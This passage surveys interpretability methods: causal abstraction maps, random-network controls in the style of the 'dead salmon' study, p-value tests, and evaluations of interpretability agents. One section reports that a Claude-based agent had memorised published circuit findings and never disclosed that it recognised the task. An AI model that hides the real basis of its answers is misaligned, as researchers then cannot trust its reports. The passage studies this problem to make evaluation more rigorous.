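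Complex maps did have limits in practice. One algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, stayed at about 50 per cent with every map the researchers tried. They suspect that their map was still too small. IIA was also low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the map's training data. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. But the maps for random networks did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set wouldn't have revealed the problem.

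### Limiting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. If networks represent concepts as directions in their activations, a rotation can find those directions but can't compute much, so a high score is again evidence about the network. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps scored almost perfectly only late in training, around when the model learned the task. However, their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

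*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends linear maps on the grounds that later parts of a network can easily use linearly available information. According to the paper, nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear representation is stronger, and cite models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Part of this dispute is about what "linear" means, since a rotation can isolate the two-dimensional plane that contains the circle.

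Restricting the method to linear maps may not be enough either. In *Parasite Features* (2026), some linear maps found features that linked causally unrelated parts of a model and so imitated the variable the researchers were looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were less prone to this but failed on harder tasks. *Parasite Features* recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, which brings back the risk that the map itself produces the result.

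Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers who have no reason to expect linear features must trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and that there is no principled way to do so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer one formula. They call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E) - k(E)$$

where k measures complexity. Applied to maps, with both terms in bits, an extra layer that improves the first term by 50 but takes 400 to describe would make the explanation worse. The formula doesn't remove the difficulty, because the verdict can depend on how researchers measure k.

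### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain where activity was significantly related to the task. A scan covers thousands of small volumes, and if researchers test each one at the usual 5 per cent level, about one in twenty will pass by chance. The neuroscientists had deliberately not corrected for this.

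*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from studies of neural networks. Each of these methods has produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights:

- attribution methods, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output;
- probes;
- sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features drawn from a large dictionary;
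- causal methods, including causal abstraction and searches for circuits.

The paper adds its own example, using BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. According to the paper, correcting for the number of tests removes this result, as it does for the salmon. The correction isn't enough when a method does much better than chance on a trained network but no better than on a random one. That can easily happen because a random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". The probe can learn which is which from its own training labels, so its success doesn't show that the network had worked out the sentiment.

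### Explanations as estimates

The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. An explanation e then has an expected error

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big]$$

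where q is a question drawn from the stated range and D measures the difference between the two answers. If the questions are swaps and D is 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement, the IIA is 1 − L. The first matching in the two-input example has an error of 2/32.

Next, researchers compare the explanation with stated alternatives. They apply the whole method to B networks of the same design with random weights and count how many, n, fit at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

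$$p = \frac{n+1}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05 if none of them does as well.

Three experiments, each with 100 random networks, show how much the comparison matters. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes of random networks. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

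The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations. Its control randomised the later layers but kept the trained vectors for each token. Those vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. By the final layers, the trained model did clearly better than the randomised ones, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

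Failing this test doesn't show that trained BERT ignores sentiment. The probes' advantage over random networks grew in later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant.

Passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off the second unit finds that the first is enough to produce the output, while another who switches off the first finds that the second is enough. Their explanations are equally simple, and each fully accounts for the output. To decide between them, a researcher has to set one unit to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1 whichever unit they choose, so both units affect it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a similar case in a trained network, where two published explanations of the same model contradict each other.

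Researchers have used controls like these for years. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran "sanity checks" on saliency maps by randomising a classifier's weights, and found that some maps still looked plausible. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* for probes. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a second probe to predict it. Since the language model can't have learned those labels, a probe that predicts them well must be memorising them, so its score on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

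### Agents that already know the answer

Language models now do some of this research, which adds another way for a result to come from the method. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the parts of six circuits that human researchers had already described. For each part, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls. A second model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in a single step.

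One of the circuits was for working out who received the mango. When the researchers asked Claude about it without letting it run any experiments, Claude listed the attention heads by number and described what each did. It had evidently learned the published findings in training. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of knowing them too, so it wasn't independent either. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and seldom used the published terms, so a reader of its work could easily have missed the problem. For another circuit, Claude could guess something close to the published account without any sign of having memorised it.

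To find out whether the agent used its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until noise made up about 70 per cent of the mixture, then fell sharply. Noise should have made little difference if the agent was relying on memory alone, so they conclude that memory can't be the whole explanation. But the test can't rule out that the agent needed only enough evidence to recognise which published description applied.

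The published descriptions weren't always right, either. Researchers had labelled one head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary passages it attended most to that token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks because its answer didn't match the published label.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. The researchers exchange the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ), and separately the weights that determine what they copy (OV). The distance between two heads is

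$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much each exchange changes the model's predictions for the next token. A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. The *silhouette score* measures this on a scale from −1 to 1.

Across five tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the human experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average scores were between −0.13 and 0.07 and varied a lot from run to run. Haklay and colleagues say the test is a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found. It checks which heads belong together but not whether the description of a group is correct. It also can't detect recall, because an agent that recited the experts' groupings would get the experts' score, although that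 score would still be based on the model's behaviour rather than on agreement with a paper the agent had read.

### Controls that let a finding fail

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's mechanisms must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This means running tests that a wrong explanation would probably fail.

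Comparing a trained network with an untrained one rules out results that come from the method or from information already in the input. Randomising only some layers narrows down where a result comes from, as in the experiment on latitude and longitude. A copy of the model saved before it learned the task is a stricter comparison, because it has already learned a good deal about language.

Limiting the map rules out explanations in which the map, not the model, does the computing, but only if researchers set the limit before they see the scores. The graph for the Dallas question and the Jacobian lens are less exposed to this problem than distributed alignment search because neither adjusts its features to make a swap succeed, but both still need the other controls.

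Testing on new inputs rules out maps that have memorised their training examples, such as the ones that failed on unfamiliar names. It also separates meanings that coincided by chance. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mentions only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that responds to all of them could represent either "doctor" or "male", a difference that matters when checking the model for bias. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse would help show which it represents.

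Predicting the result before the intervention rules out explanations that researchers adjust afterwards to fit it. The prediction also has to be specific, for example that the answer will change from "Austin" to "Sacramento", not merely that it will stop being "Austin". If nobody has described the circuit yet, a correct prediction can't have come from memory, even when the agent making it may have read the literature.
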